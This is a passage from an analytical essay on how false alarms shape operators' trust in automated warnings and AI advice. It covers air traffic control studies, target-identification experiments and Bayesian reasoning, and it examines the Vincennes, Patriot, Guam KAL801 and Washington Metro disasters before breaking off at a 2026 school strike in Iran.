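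*Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008) reports much anecdotal evidence of frequent nuisance alerts in air traffic control but few formal studies. Conflict alerts warn controllers that two aircraft may come too close together. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined radar tracks around 497 conflict alerts issued at five facilities and found that 47% were false.

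Facilities with more false alerts did not have more missed or late responses to true alerts, as would be expected if false alerts had made controllers less responsive. Aircraft at those facilities also did not lose their required separation more often. Controllers often acted before the alert sounded.

Those early responses suggest why the false alerts did so little damage. Controllers were evidently watching the traffic, so they could spot conflicts without relying on alerts and judge false alerts from the display. Many false alerts were probably also easy to understand. A controller may know that one of two converging aircraft is about to turn, while the alerting system projects its current course forward. The resulting alert is unnecessary, but its cause is obvious, so it gives the controller little reason to distrust the next one. Dixon's students, however, heard false alarms that they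 could not explain from the gauge.

The field study cannot completely rule out a cry-wolf effect. Comparing the five facilities can reveal harm only if it grows with the rate of false alerts, so the comparison would not show whether false alerts slowed controllers equally at all five. Five facilities are also too few to reveal a weak trend.

Some systems perform far worse than these did. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* (2024) describes a West African system that produced 315 conflict alerts in 11 months. Experts judged 313 of them false. The study also raises the possibility that controllers start to disregard other alarms that share a sound with the false conflict alerts. They could then dismiss an accurate low-altitude warning because a different alarm had so often been wrong.

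### Rejected advice in a target-identification task

People may also reject correct advice from a system with no record of false alarms, perhaps because they have already made up their minds. Horowitz and Kahn (2024) studied this in an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries and found that automation bias varied with experience of AI in a pattern like the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate how much they understand. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy.

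Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to classify an aircraft as friendly or enemy from the shape of its wings and tail. An AI or a human analyst then recommended an answer, right or wrong at random, and participants could keep their own answer or switch. Kahn and her co-authors compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The researchers measured errors only in the easier trials with AI advice, in which participants could check the aircraft's features against a guide.

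| | West Point cadets | Matched public |
|---|---|---|
| Trials analysed | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to wrong AI advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Coded as rejecting correct AI advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |

Kahn and her co-authors concluded that both groups were much more likely to reject correct advice than to follow wrong advice. The percentages do not support this comparison, because each is a share of all the trials analysed, including those in which that error was impossible. For example, nobody can follow wrong advice when the advice is right. In trials with wrong advice, the cadets followed it about 8% of the time and the public about 18%, after adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores.

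A more serious problem is that the 229 recorded rejections of correct advice almost certainly include cases where cadets already agreed with the AI and kept their answer. If half of the cadets' 516 trials came with correct advice, 229 rejections would mean that they rejected nearly 90% of it. But they had identified 77% of aircraft correctly in practice, so they should have agreed with correct advice from the start in most cases.

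The 44% and 45% therefore do not show that disuse was the more common error or that the two groups were equally averse to AI. The public identified only 52% of the practice aircraft correctly, so they probably disagreed with correct advice more often than the cadets did. Measuring how often each group rejected correct advice would require counting only the trials where the AI was right and the person's first answer was wrong.

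Even that count would not show why people kept their answers. As Kahn and colleagues acknowledge, someone confident in their first answer behaves the same way as someone who distrusts the AI.

The evidence that cadets were less likely to follow wrong advice is stronger, but the reason for the difference is uncertain. The public took part in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI tools were much more familiar. Kahn and her co-authors argue that this gap matters little because identifying aircraft does not depend on knowledge of technology. They favor military and AI training as the explanation, though they accept that the study cannot prove it. Cadets did respond to testing, switching their answers nearly twice as often when the source of the advice had reportedly been tested extensively as when testing was still under way. The matched public switched almost equally often in both cases.

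### What decides which error dominates

In four experiments by Manzey and colleagues, 256 people responded to alarms of which between 10% and 90% were true. When participants could not check the alarms and half or fewer were true, most left a significant number unanswered. Access to the underlying data greatly reduced this cry-wolf effect. The benefit depended on workload from other tasks, but not on how much effort a check took.

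Sometimes the evidence is so clear that people have little need for an alert. Song and Wolfe (2026), in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, showed drivers short dashcam videos, some with a warning tone as a hazard began. In one experiment every tone was true, and drivers located hazards faster with the tones than without. In the next, 80% of tones were true for one group and 50% for another, and neither group detected hazards faster or more accurately than without tones. The false alarms may have led drivers to ignore the tones, but the second experiment also differed in that half its videos contained no hazard. Drivers were already about 93% accurate, so the tones could add little, and ignoring them was hardly disuse.

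When workload is high, operators may not have time to look at the evidence, even if it is visible. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005) asked 39 student pilots to fly a simulated drone, search for targets and watch for system failures. Every group caught every failure when workload was low, but when it was high, pilots without an aid caught 92% of failures, those with a miss-prone aid caught 58%, and those with a false-alarm-prone aid caught 42%. After an alert, this last group took an average of 16 seconds to look at the gauges, compared with 4.5 seconds for pilots with a perfect aid, and then spent about seven seconds longer on the gauges before responding. The percentages are imprecise because each pilot faced only ten failures, but three false alarms were enough to produce this hesitation.

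The kind of false alarm probably matters as well, although none of these experiments varied it directly. An operator who can see why an alert was wrong can discount similar alerts and still trust the rest. If false alarms seem arbitrary, the operator has no basis for trusting one alert more than another.

Finally, the best response depends on what each error costs. Let p be the chance that an alert is true, and count the harm from an unnecessary response as 1 and the harm from a miss as k. Complying immediately then has an expected cost of 1 − p, and ignoring the alert has an expected cost of kp. A check that always reveals the truth costs only the time and effort it takes, c, so it is the best choice when

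c < min(1 − p, kp)

If both errors are equally bad, a check is most valuable when half of the alerts are true. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, a check is most valuable when only one alert in 11 is true. This is roughly the PPV of the air-defence system over a peaceful sea. An operator there who has seen ten false labels for every true one will be strongly tempted not to check.

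## How do earlier false targets distort the reading of accurate feedback?

An operator who has seen ten false labels for every true one has good reason to expect the next label to be false. That record should inform the operator's prior, the estimate of how likely a target is before any new evidence arrives. It causes errors when it also changes how the operator reads the new evidence, making an accurate signal seem weak or appear to mean its opposite.

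### A low prior and a misread signal

Bayes' rule keeps the prior and the evidence apart. In odds form, it is

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the evidence is when a real target is present than when none is. For an alert, it equals the hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate, so a detector with a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 10% has a likelihood ratio of 9.

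Suppose an operator estimates from experience that a target has a 5% chance of being real, or odds of 1 to 19. An alert from this detector raises the odds to 9 to 19, or a 32% chance. A second, equally strong alert from an independent detector raises them to 81 to 19, or an 81% chance.

An operator who disregards the second alert because they doubted the first keeps their estimate at 32%. Doubting the first alert was reasonable, since it was still more likely to be false than true. But the 5% prior already accounts for the earlier false alarms, so using them again to dismiss the second alert counts them twice.

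Some discounting is justified. If a single fault triggered both alerts, the second adds no information and the chance of a real target stays at 32%. Earlier false alarms may also mean that the detector is broken. Suppose both alerts come from one detector, and the operator thinks there is a one-in-five chance that it is broken and alerts half the time whether or not a target is present. Two alerts then raise the chance of a real target from 5% to only 39%. This doubt is specific enough for a technician to confirm or rule out, which isn't possible when an operator calls the second alert weak only because they have already decided there is no target.

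One way to tell the difference is to check whether the operator also discounts evidence that there is no target. An all-clear from the detector in the example is nine times more likely without a target than with one, so one alert and one all-clear cancel out and the chance of a target stays at 5%. An operator who treats the alert as only a threefold increase in the odds, but the all-clear as a full ninefold decrease, puts the chance at 1.7%. After another such pair, the figure falls to 0.6%, so the operator has become more certain that there is no target even though the evidence was balanced. Psychologists call this confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that fits an existing belief and to give it more weight than evidence against it.

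### Expectations, spreading distrust and blame

People who expect one kind of event may interpret whatever they see as that event. In December 2024, during a Houthi missile and drone attack on a US carrier group, the crew of the cruiser USS Gettysburg mistook a US Navy jet for another incoming missile and shot it down, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*.

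Distrust can also spread from one fault to unrelated outputs. An operator who learns that a classifier mislabelled an airliner may doubt the altitude on the same screen, even though it comes from different equipment. Operators should distrust only outputs that could share the cause of the error. For example, if a bad transponder signal produced the wrong label, other readings from that transponder are suspect, but the radar's range measurement is not.

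One proposed explanation is that people expect machines to be perfect, so a single visible error reduces their trust in a machine more than it would their trust in a person. The review *Advice from artificial intelligence* notes that people who have seen an AI adviser make a mistake may turn to a human one, even if the AI is usually better. But the evidence for this "perfect automation schema" is mixed. Rieger, Kugler and colleagues, who studied it with a simulated X-ray task, point out that more recent research contradicts the earlier findings.

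Operators may also blame the system for their own mistakes. In an experiment reported in *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2020), one member of each pair made decisions with an automated aid while the other watched. The decision-makers tended to attribute bad outcomes to the system more than to their own limitations. This tendency can turn accurate feedback into a reason for more distrust. Suppose an operator overrules a correct "hostile" label and the aircraft attacks. The attack should raise the operator's opinion of the classifier. If the operator instead remembers that the label appeared late or looked doubtful, they count the attack as another system failure.

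### Alerts that nobody checks

Operators often never find out whether the alerts they dismissed were real. Suppose a system gives 100 alerts, of which 20 are real. The operator accepts 20 and finds that 10 of those are real, then dismisses the other 80 without checking and logs them as false. The log now has a 10% rate of real alerts instead of the correct 20%, because the operator recorded 10 real targets as false alarms.

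The log will keep supporting the operator's low opinion of the system. If the operator matches their response rate to that record, as most people did in the experiment by Bliss and colleagues, they will accept only 10 of the next 100 alerts. If half of those are real, the log will show that 5% of the 100 alerts were true, and the operator will then accept only five of the next 100. The logged share of true alerts will halve each round even though the system has not changed. Choosing alerts more skilfully cannot fix this, because the logged share can never exceed the share that the operator accepts.

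Counting only the 20 alerts that the operator followed up gives a different wrong answer. Ten were real, which suggests a PPV of 50%, but this is too high because the operator picked the more promising alerts. It also makes the operator look like a good judge, although they missed half of the real targets. The psychologists Hillel Einhorn and Robin Hogarth described this problem in 1978. An employer who sees how hired applicants perform, but not how rejected ones would have performed, can become confident in their own judgment without having tested it. In the alert example, following up a random sample of the 80 dismissed alerts would show that about one in eight was real.

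How long the false belief lasts depends on whether operators find out about the targets they missed. If an attacker gets through to a ship, the crew learn at once that the log was wrong, but the attack may kill some of them. A tumour that a doctor dismissed as a false positive may take years to cause symptoms, and by then nobody may connect it with the alert.

Operators who check nearly every alert avoid this problem. *A Process Model of Trust in Automation* (Zuniga, McCurry and Trafton, 2014) describes an experiment in which 60 students steered a simulated mining drill while an alarm signaled when a cart in a hidden window was full. Each student used one of four alarms with the same sensitivity but different thresholds. The strictest detected 67% of full carts and gave false alarms for 3% of the others, while the most lenient detected 91% and gave false alarms for 15%. On average, students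 responded to about 97% of alarms, with no significant difference between the four versions. Checking took only one click and showed them each time whether the alarm was correct.

However, the students did not adapt to the alarm's misses. They looked at the cart without prompting about equally often whether the alarm missed 9% of full carts or 33%. The program never told them when the alarm had missed one, and Zuniga and colleagues suggest that students might have adapted if it had.

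### An experiment with complete feedback

Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, tested whether feedback helps people make better use of an aid. Eighty students in Tel Aviv acted as quality inspectors, deciding from the length of bars in a picture whether a product was faulty. Half of the products were faulty. The students first worked alone, then judged 200 pictures with an aid that showed a red cue for "sort out" or a green one for "pass".

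One aid was right 90% of the time and the other 70%. The students' own sensitivity (d′) was 1.79, between the better aid's 2.6 and the worse aid's 1.05. Half of the students with each aid learned after every decision whether they had been right. In the table, compliance is the average shift in the students' thresholds after a red cue, and reliance is the average shift after a green cue.

| | Better aid, feedback | Better aid, no feedback | Worse aid, feedback | Worse aid, no feedback |
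|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity of student and aid together (d′) | 2.48 | 2.00 | 1.61 | 1.60 |
| Compliance with red cues | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Reliance on green cues | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Trust in the aid (1 to 5) | 3.4 | 3.3 | 2.1 | 2.4 |

Without feedback, students with the better aid did not do significantly better than students working alone. With feedback, they used the aid more and did much better, though still slightly worse than if they had followed every cue. Students with the worse aid did worse than they had alone, and feedback did not change their performance. Wiczorek and Meyer concluded that feedback can reduce disuse of a good aid but not misuse of a poor one.

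Feedback changed students' behaviour but not how much they said they trusted the aid, so it probably did not work by repairing trust. Students who received feedback also became more confident in their decisions, so it did not make them humbler. Wiczorek and Meyer suspect that people treat an aid as a teammate, and so give its advice some weight even when the advice is poor and add their own judgment even when doing so is harmful.

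The claim that students misused the worse aid is less secure than it looks. If an aid's errors are unrelated to a person's own errors, even a weak cue adds information. With equally common outcomes and equal penalties, the ideal shift in the person's threshold is

ln[PPV / (1 − PPV)] / d′

where d′ is the person's own sensitivity. For these students, this gives about 1.2 with the better aid and 0.5 with the worse one. With feedback, the average shifts were very close to both figures. Consistent shifts of that size would have produced a joint d′ of about 2.8 and 2.0, well above the 2.48 and 1.61 that the students achieved.

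On this reading, students with feedback gave both aids about the right weight on average but did so inconsistently, perhaps following a cue on one doubtful picture and overruling one on the next. Alternatively, the worse aid may have tended to fail on the same pictures as the students. In that case its cues added little, and Wiczorek and Meyer are right that students should have ignored them. The published averages are not enough to determine which explanation is correct.

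Few operators get feedback as good as the students got. It came after every decision, even when the student had overruled the aid, so students could always work out whether the aid had been right. All the students also had 80 practice trials with feedback, so even the groups "without feedback" began with a fair idea of how good their aid was. Wiczorek and Meyer note that in many real settings people receive only a summary afterwards. That summary will be inaccurate if the operator never follows up dismissed alerts.

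### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988, the crew of the US cruiser Vincennes mislabelled Iran Air Flight 655, misread accurate data about it, and shot it down over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. According to the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), the ship's Aegis combat system tracked the aircraft's position, speed and altitude accurately. But it could not identify aircraft types, and its radar operators could not tell a large aircraft from a small one. The investigation therefore does not support accounts in which the crew rejected a correct classification, such as Kahn and colleagues' statement that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner.

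The ship was in a gun battle with Iranian small boats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that both civilian and military aircraft used. An operator first labelled the track "unknown, assumed enemy". The identification supervisor then saw a military transponder code that US intelligence associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, and announced a possible F-14.

The code almost certainly came from a different aircraft. The supervisor had selected the airliner's track as it left Bandar Abbas, but the device that read transponder codes did not follow a selected track automatically, so it stayed pointed near the airfield for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on. The investigators concluded that the device could have picked up a military aircraft on the ground, because atmospheric conditions that day carried signals unusually far. The main system recorded only the airliner's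 actual code, 6760, in a mode that both civilian and military aircraft use.

The crew had a chance to correct the mistake by checking the flight schedule. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, a sailor looked but found no matching flight, partly because the room was dark, the flight had left 27 minutes late and the schedule involved a change of time zone. One officer also stood up and told the captain that the aircraft might be a commercial flight, and the captain raised his hand in acknowledgment.

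The false F-14 report affected how the crew interpreted later information. The airliner climbed throughout its flight, passing 12,000 feet about 14 miles from the ship. Around then, the tactical information coordinator, who passed reports on the aircraft to the rest of the team, began to say it was descending. His own display would have shown it climbing. The captain's air-defence adviser also had a display, but he passed on the reports without looking at it. He told the investigators that he "had no reason to doubt them."

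Navy medical officers suggested that this was "scenario fulfillment", in which a person convinced of one version of events unconsciously distorts new data to fit it. Three other crew members also believed the aircraft was descending, but the investigators could not establish whether they had concluded this independently.

There are simpler explanations. The investigators thought the coordinator might have read out only the decreasing distance to the aircraft and listeners might have mistaken it for altitude. He could also have confused the distance and altitude on his display.

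*The Vicennes incident*, a Naval Postgraduate School paper, explores whether a change of track number contributed. The airliner began as track 4474 and became 4131 when the system matched it with a nearby ship's track. Its old number then went to a distant US Navy jet. Moore County Airport's *Today in Aviation History* quotes an account in which the captain asked about 4474 and his crew told him it was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the Navy jet.

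The official timeline gives this theory some support. It records that an operator briefly selected track 4474, which was then 110 miles away and travelling at 448 knots. The airliner never flew faster than about 385 knots before the missiles hit it, yet the ship afterwards reported its speed as 445 knots. But the system had dropped track 4474 before the coordinator reported a descent in the last half-minute, so the swap cannot easily explain those reports.

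The crew's memories are not a reliable guide to what they saw. Several crew members recalled an altitude of 7,800 feet. The investigators traced one of these recollections to the aircraft's altitude 33 seconds after the first missile hit, as the wreckage fell.

Reversing a piece of evidence is worse than ignoring it, whatever caused the wrong reports. Suppose a commander thinks there is a 50% chance that an aircraft is hostile, and an airliner is nine times as likely to be climbing as an attacker. An accurate report of a climb should lower that chance to 10%. Ignoring the report leaves it at 50%, while mistaking the climb for a descent that is equally strong evidence of an attack raises it to 90%.

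The crew also read too much into the pilot's silence. The ship sent five warnings on the military distress frequency and four on the civilian one, and got no answer. The investigators thought the airline pilot, busy with take-off and air traffic control, was probably not listening to the civilian distress frequency. If so, an airliner was about as likely to stay silent as an attacker, so the silence should barely have changed the odds that the aircraft was hostile.

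The crew's prior was easier to defend. Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, and its fighters had flown during a sea battle in April. US intelligence had also warned of an attack around the Fourth of July. However, ten civilian flights were due to leave the same airfield that day. The frigate USS Sides was also tracking the aircraft. Its captain judged that the aircraft was not a threat, and some of his crew thought it was carrying pilgrims. But Sides was not in a gun battle, and the aircraft was not heading towards it.

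Senior officers disagreed about how much the altitude reports mattered. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, thought the final report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted it was decisive, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still have attacked. The investigators concluded that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the data in his combat system.

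### Stanislav Petrov and judging by results

In 1983, a computerised Soviet warning system reported an American missile launch. Keating (2026) recounts in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks* that Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly believed the warning was false and did not alert his superiors. Petrov later explained that he expected a real first strike to involve far more than the five missiles the system reported.

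Like the Vincennes crew, Petrov compared a warning with his idea of what an attack would look like. That can be sound reasoning. A surprise attack was very unlikely on any given night, and if a real one would probably involve hundreds of missiles, a report of only five was weak evidence of war. But if that assumption about American plans had been wrong, the same reasoning would have led him to dismiss a real attack that began with a few missiles.

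Petrov's success does little to show that he reasoned well, because an officer who dismissed every warning without thinking would probably have made the same decision. A better test would be how he would have responded if independent evidence, such as ground radar, had confirmed the launch. An officer with a justified low prior would have changed his mind, while one who had stopped listening to warnings would have found a reason to doubt the radar too.

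A disaster does not prove that the person who made the final decision reasoned badly. Crowe argued that the Vincennes captain should be judged on what he knew when he fired. The captain had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire, and much of what his crew told him was wrong. That defence applies less well to the people who supplied the information. They reported a climbing aircraft as descending, which would have been just as wrong if the aircraft had been an F-14 on its way to attack. In that case, though, the Navy would have had little reason to review the tapes and discover the error.

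## What happens when a known misclassification is left in place?

The crew of the Vincennes had less than four minutes to discover that a label was wrong. In four other disasters, people had known about a fault in the system for months or years, although in the most recent case the evidence of that knowledge comes from unnamed officials.

If a fault is left in place, operators may eventually act on a false positive, as Patriot missile crews did in Iraq in 2003. The people who run the system may also block or ignore its false alarms and so miss a real danger, as happened at Guam in 1997 and in Washington in 2009.

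### Patriot missiles, Iraq, 2003

Patriot is a US Army air-defence system that tracks objects by radar, classifies them and guides missiles towards them, largely automatically. During the invasion of Iraq, it was used to stop ballistic missiles. Its crews could also fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar transmitters. It classified a British Tornado jet as an anti-radiation missile and a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. Patriot missiles destroyed both aircraft, killing three people, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon.

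The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) explains the first error. Patriot's computer recognised hostile missiles by their flight profile and other signs, including the lack of a reply to a friend-or-foe signal. The criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered many models from around the world, and the Tornado met them as it descended towards its base in Kuwait. The British board of inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

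The US military already knew that the friend-or-foe check (IFF) was unreliable. In this check, a ground unit transmits a signal and equipment on a friendly aircraft sends back a code. The encrypted version, Mode 4, performed very poorly in Iraq. The Defense Science Board called this "not exactly a surprise", because the same weakness had shown up in many training exercises. Its members were puzzled that the problem had never attracted enough support for a lasting fix. Neither the Defense Science Board nor the British board reported in its public summary that anyone had known before the war how easily a descending jet could be mistaken for a missile, but the full US report is classified.

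Training did not prepare crews to compensate for these weaknesses. The British board found that Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They practised recognising generic threats rather than the specific threats from Iraq, and spent little effort on identifying false alarms. The Defense Science Board noted that this largely automatic operation suits a heavy missile attack. But there were only nine engagements of ballistic missiles during the war, compared with some 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft.

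Because there were so many friendly aircraft, a missing IFF reply was weak evidence of an enemy. Suppose that enemy missiles never reply and that 1% of friendly aircraft fail to. A missing reply then multiplies the odds of a missile by 100, but with starting odds of 9 to 41,000, the chance of a missile is only about 2%. If 10% of friendly aircraft fail to reply, the chance is about 0.2%. A matching flight profile adds evidence, but less if the criteria are so broad that ordinary jets often meet them.

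In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, a Patriot crew in Kuwait shot down a Tornado that its system had misclassified as an anti-radiation missile, killing both airmen. The crew had been watching for ballistic missiles. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it could reach its headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. It also lacked the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used. When the radar display showed a missile heading straight for the battery, the crew sent an IFF signal, got no reply, and had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

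The IFF check gave the crew little independent evidence, because the computer also used the lack of a reply to classify the track. The British board concluded that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

The Defense Science Board gave few public details about the loss of the F/A-18. It also described a third incident, in which a US pilot fired on a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy missile site. According to Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*, a Patriot system had mistakenly tracked the fighter before the pilot fired.

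US Central Command found no negligence in the Tornado case and concluded that the battery's crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, as *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports. The British board agreed that the crew had followed the rules, but criticised the rules themselves, the classification criteria, the training and the battery's isolation. It also concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure, that gave no warning in the cockpit. Ground staff had checked the equipment before the engines started.

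The weakness seen in exercises may therefore not be why this particular aircraft failed to reply. The Defense Science Board warned that there was often too little data to identify exact causes. CNAS (2017), the think tank that published *Patriot Wars* by Army engineering psychologist John Hawley (2017), likewise described a complex mix of human and machine failures. But anyone who knew that friendly aircraft often failed to reply still had reason to doubt what silence meant, whatever its cause.

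Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and the Defense Science Board judged eight of the engagements successful and the ninth probably successful. It also engaged the two friendly aircraft, so 18% of its 11 targets were false, even though only about one coalition flight in 20,000 ended in a mistaken attack. The board recommended giving operators more oversight and control, and fixing Mode 4.

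### Korean Air Flight 801, Guam, 1997

A minimum safe altitude warning system compares an aircraft's height and predicted path with a terrain map, and alerts air traffic controllers if the aircraft is too low. Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) officials said the system at Guam had produced too many nuisance warnings. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, asked for documents on the problem. According to the NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report* on Flight 801, the FAA could not explain the specific reasons for its response to the nuisance warnings.

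The FAA blocked the approach radar's warnings for all aircraft within 54 nautical miles of the radar. The system covered only 55 miles, so it could now give warnings only in a one-mile-wide ring far from the airport, less than 4% of the original area. In signal-detection terms, this was like raising the threshold so high that no reading could reach it, which eliminated hits as well as false alarms.

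The change took effect in February 1995 as a temporary measure, and many people knew about it. The Guam radar facility had requested it, a regional office had approved it, and an FAA technical centre had written the software. FAA inspectors noted in July 1995 that the warnings were blocked. Because the agency had no established policy on the system, they recorded this as "informational", so nobody had to follow it up. New software in April 1996 kept the block. Inspectors did not mention the block in their report after another inspection in April 1997.

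Pilots may never have heard about the change. According to the 1995 inspection report, the FAA had issued a notice, but neither the NTSB nor the FAA could find it, and the FAA said it would not normally issue one for this kind of change.

Blocking the warnings took away the controllers' chance to judge them. The controller on duty on the night of the accident had set his approach radar screen to display altitude warnings, but none would appear for an aircraft near the airport, even if it was about to hit a hill.

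On 6 August 1997, a Boeing 747 from Seoul approached Guam at night. The glideslope, a radio beam that guides pilots down to the runway, was out of service, and the crew talked about whether it was working. They were supposed to stay above 1,440 feet until passing a radio beacon on Nimitz Hill, but the aircraft hit the hill at about 660 feet, just before the beacon and more than three miles from the runway. Of the 254 people on board, 228 died, according to the FAA's *Boeing 747-300*.

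The NTSB found that a working system would have given a visual and audible warning about 64 seconds before impact, which would probably have alerted the radar controller (FAA, *KAL801 Findings*, 2022). A separate radar system, which the FAA had not blocked, gave a visual warning only about six seconds before the crash.

It is less certain that 64 seconds would have been enough. The crash happened at about 1:42:26 a.m., so the warning would have begun at about 1:41:22. The controller was covering three positions while a colleague was on a break, and at that moment he was on a call with a controller in Oakland that ended eight seconds later. He could no longer speak to the pilots because they had switched to the tower's frequency. If he had waited for the call to end, 56 seconds would have remained for him to contact the tower, for the tower to warn the crew, and for the crew to climb.

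The NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report* gives the probable cause as the captain's failure to properly brief and fly the approach and the other two crew members' failure to monitor him effectively. Contributing factors included the captain's fatigue, the airline's poor training, the FAA's intentional blocking of the warnings, and the FAA's failure to manage the system adequately. The FAA's own summary of the cause attributes the block to "reliability concerns" and omits the failure to manage the system.

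The FAA adjusted the software to reduce false alerts and restored the warnings 17 days after the crash. Controllers then received about 18 nuisance alarms a day. At that rate, blocking the warnings would have spared them about 16,000 alarms between February 1995 and the crash. If each took ten seconds to check, that is about 45 hours of attention over two and a half years. Avoiding that work did not justify losing a warning that might have saved 228 lives. But this comparison assumes that controllers would have checked the 16,000th alarm as carefully as the first.

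### Washington Metro, Fort Totten, 2009

Washington's Metro detects trains by sending an electrical signal through each section of track. A train's wheels divert the signal away from the receiver, so the control system treats the section as occupied and slows or stops the trains behind. The designers intended any fault to be safe, so a failed circuit should make an empty section appear occupied.

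Circuit B2-304, near Fort Totten station, began producing this kind of false positive in December 2007, after technicians replaced a component at one end. Between trains, it flickered between vacant and occupied, which staff called "bobbing". On 17 June 2009, a crew replaced the component at the other end and had to raise the transmitter's power from 30% to 55%. This strengthened a stray signal in the electronics until the receiver could register it as the real one. For the next five days, the circuit missed almost every train, showing vacant when it was occupied, according to the NTSB's *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010).

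The crew that installed the new component knew the circuit was bobbing. Its leader reported this, and the maintenance centre opened a work order. Managers never saw the order because they reviewed only those linked to an "incident ticket", and this one had none. Other technicians soon tested the circuit during a routine inspection and also saw it bobbing, but did not report it to the maintenance centre. Nobody acted on the work order before the accident.

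Engineers at the transit authority had known about the more dangerous type of fault since 2005. In June of that year, a circuit near Rosslyn station failed to detect two stopped trains in succession. The drivers behind them had to brake by hand and stopped an estimated 50 and 20 feet short. One engineer learned of the near-collisions only because he overheard a conversation. He and his colleagues discovered that a faulty circuit could detect a test device at either end but miss one in the middle. They issued a bulletin requiring a test in the middle and wrote software to search past records for trains that had disappeared from the system.

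Neither measure lasted. The NTSB interviewed five technicians and a supervisor, all of whom had worked on train control in 2005, and none knew about that bulletin. The software fell into disuse. At Fort Totten, the technicians who did the routine inspection tested only near the transmitter, where B2-304 still worked. The leader of the installation crew said her team had tested three points, but the NTSB doubted that one of them was in the middle, because the circuit consistently failed there when the NTSB tested it.

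Controllers had little chance of noticing the problem. Each week, the control centre's software gave about 5,000 alarms for circuits that showed a train when none was present, and about 3,000 for circuits that showed no train where the software predicted one. Together they averaged one alarm every 75 seconds, shared among three control desks. About 100 of the system's 3,000 circuits caused most of the alarms. The authority classed these alarms as "minor", so the software deleted them after 60 seconds if nobody responded.

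The software also deleted more than 1,000 "ghost trains" a week. If every sign of a train disappeared from the track for 30 seconds, the software removed the train from the display without an alarm. This rule reduced clutter from bobbing circuits, but it could remove a real train that the circuits had stopped detecting.

Bobbing circuits really were faulty, so the software was right to report them and the alarms were not strictly false. Controllers learned to treat the alarms as routine because bobbing seldom seemed to threaten safety. When B2-304 began failing to detect trains, its alarms fell into the same minor category, so a correct warning of a deadly fault looked like thousands of others.

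The circuit failed to detect trains for five days without a collision because most of them kept moving. When a train disappeared from the system, it stopped receiving speed commands and began to slow, but it usually coasted into the next section, where the system detected it again. On 22 June, train 214 entered the section at only about 25 mph because of congestion ahead, and stopped inside it. The control system had halted the train behind, number 112, but now commanded it to accelerate to 55 mph because the track ahead appeared clear. Power to the track failed 48 seconds later as the trains collided. Nine people died, including the driver of train 112.

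The operator had pressed the emergency brake, but a curve and a fence had hidden the stopped train until it was too late. The NTSB thought she had probably come to trust the system because it had often stopped her train for others ahead and then started it again. This was reliance in Meyer's sense, and she had no practical way to check the system.

The NTSB named two probable causes: the failure of the circuit's electronics, and the authority's failure to ensure that staff used the test developed after Rosslyn. It did not blame the controllers. It said that so many alarms would have "thoroughly desensitized" them, and that it was unclear what they were supposed to do about an alarm. The NTSB inferred the desensitization, as investigators did not measure how controllers' responses had changed. One supervisor told investigators, "The mentality now is move trains," and the NTSB also criticised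 managers for giving train-control faults a low priority.

### The school in Minab, Iran, 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit an elementary school in the Iranian town of Minab. It was the deadliest reported strike of the war, according to 95.5 WSB's *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (2026). Reported death tolls range from 150 to 175, including at least 120 children.

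Unlike the other three disasters, this one has no published official investigation. The Pentagon began one in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike (The Jerusalem Post, *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*). US lawmakers demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), but the Pentagon had not released them by 20 September. Most of what is public about the cause comes from unnamed officials who spoke to Bloomberg.

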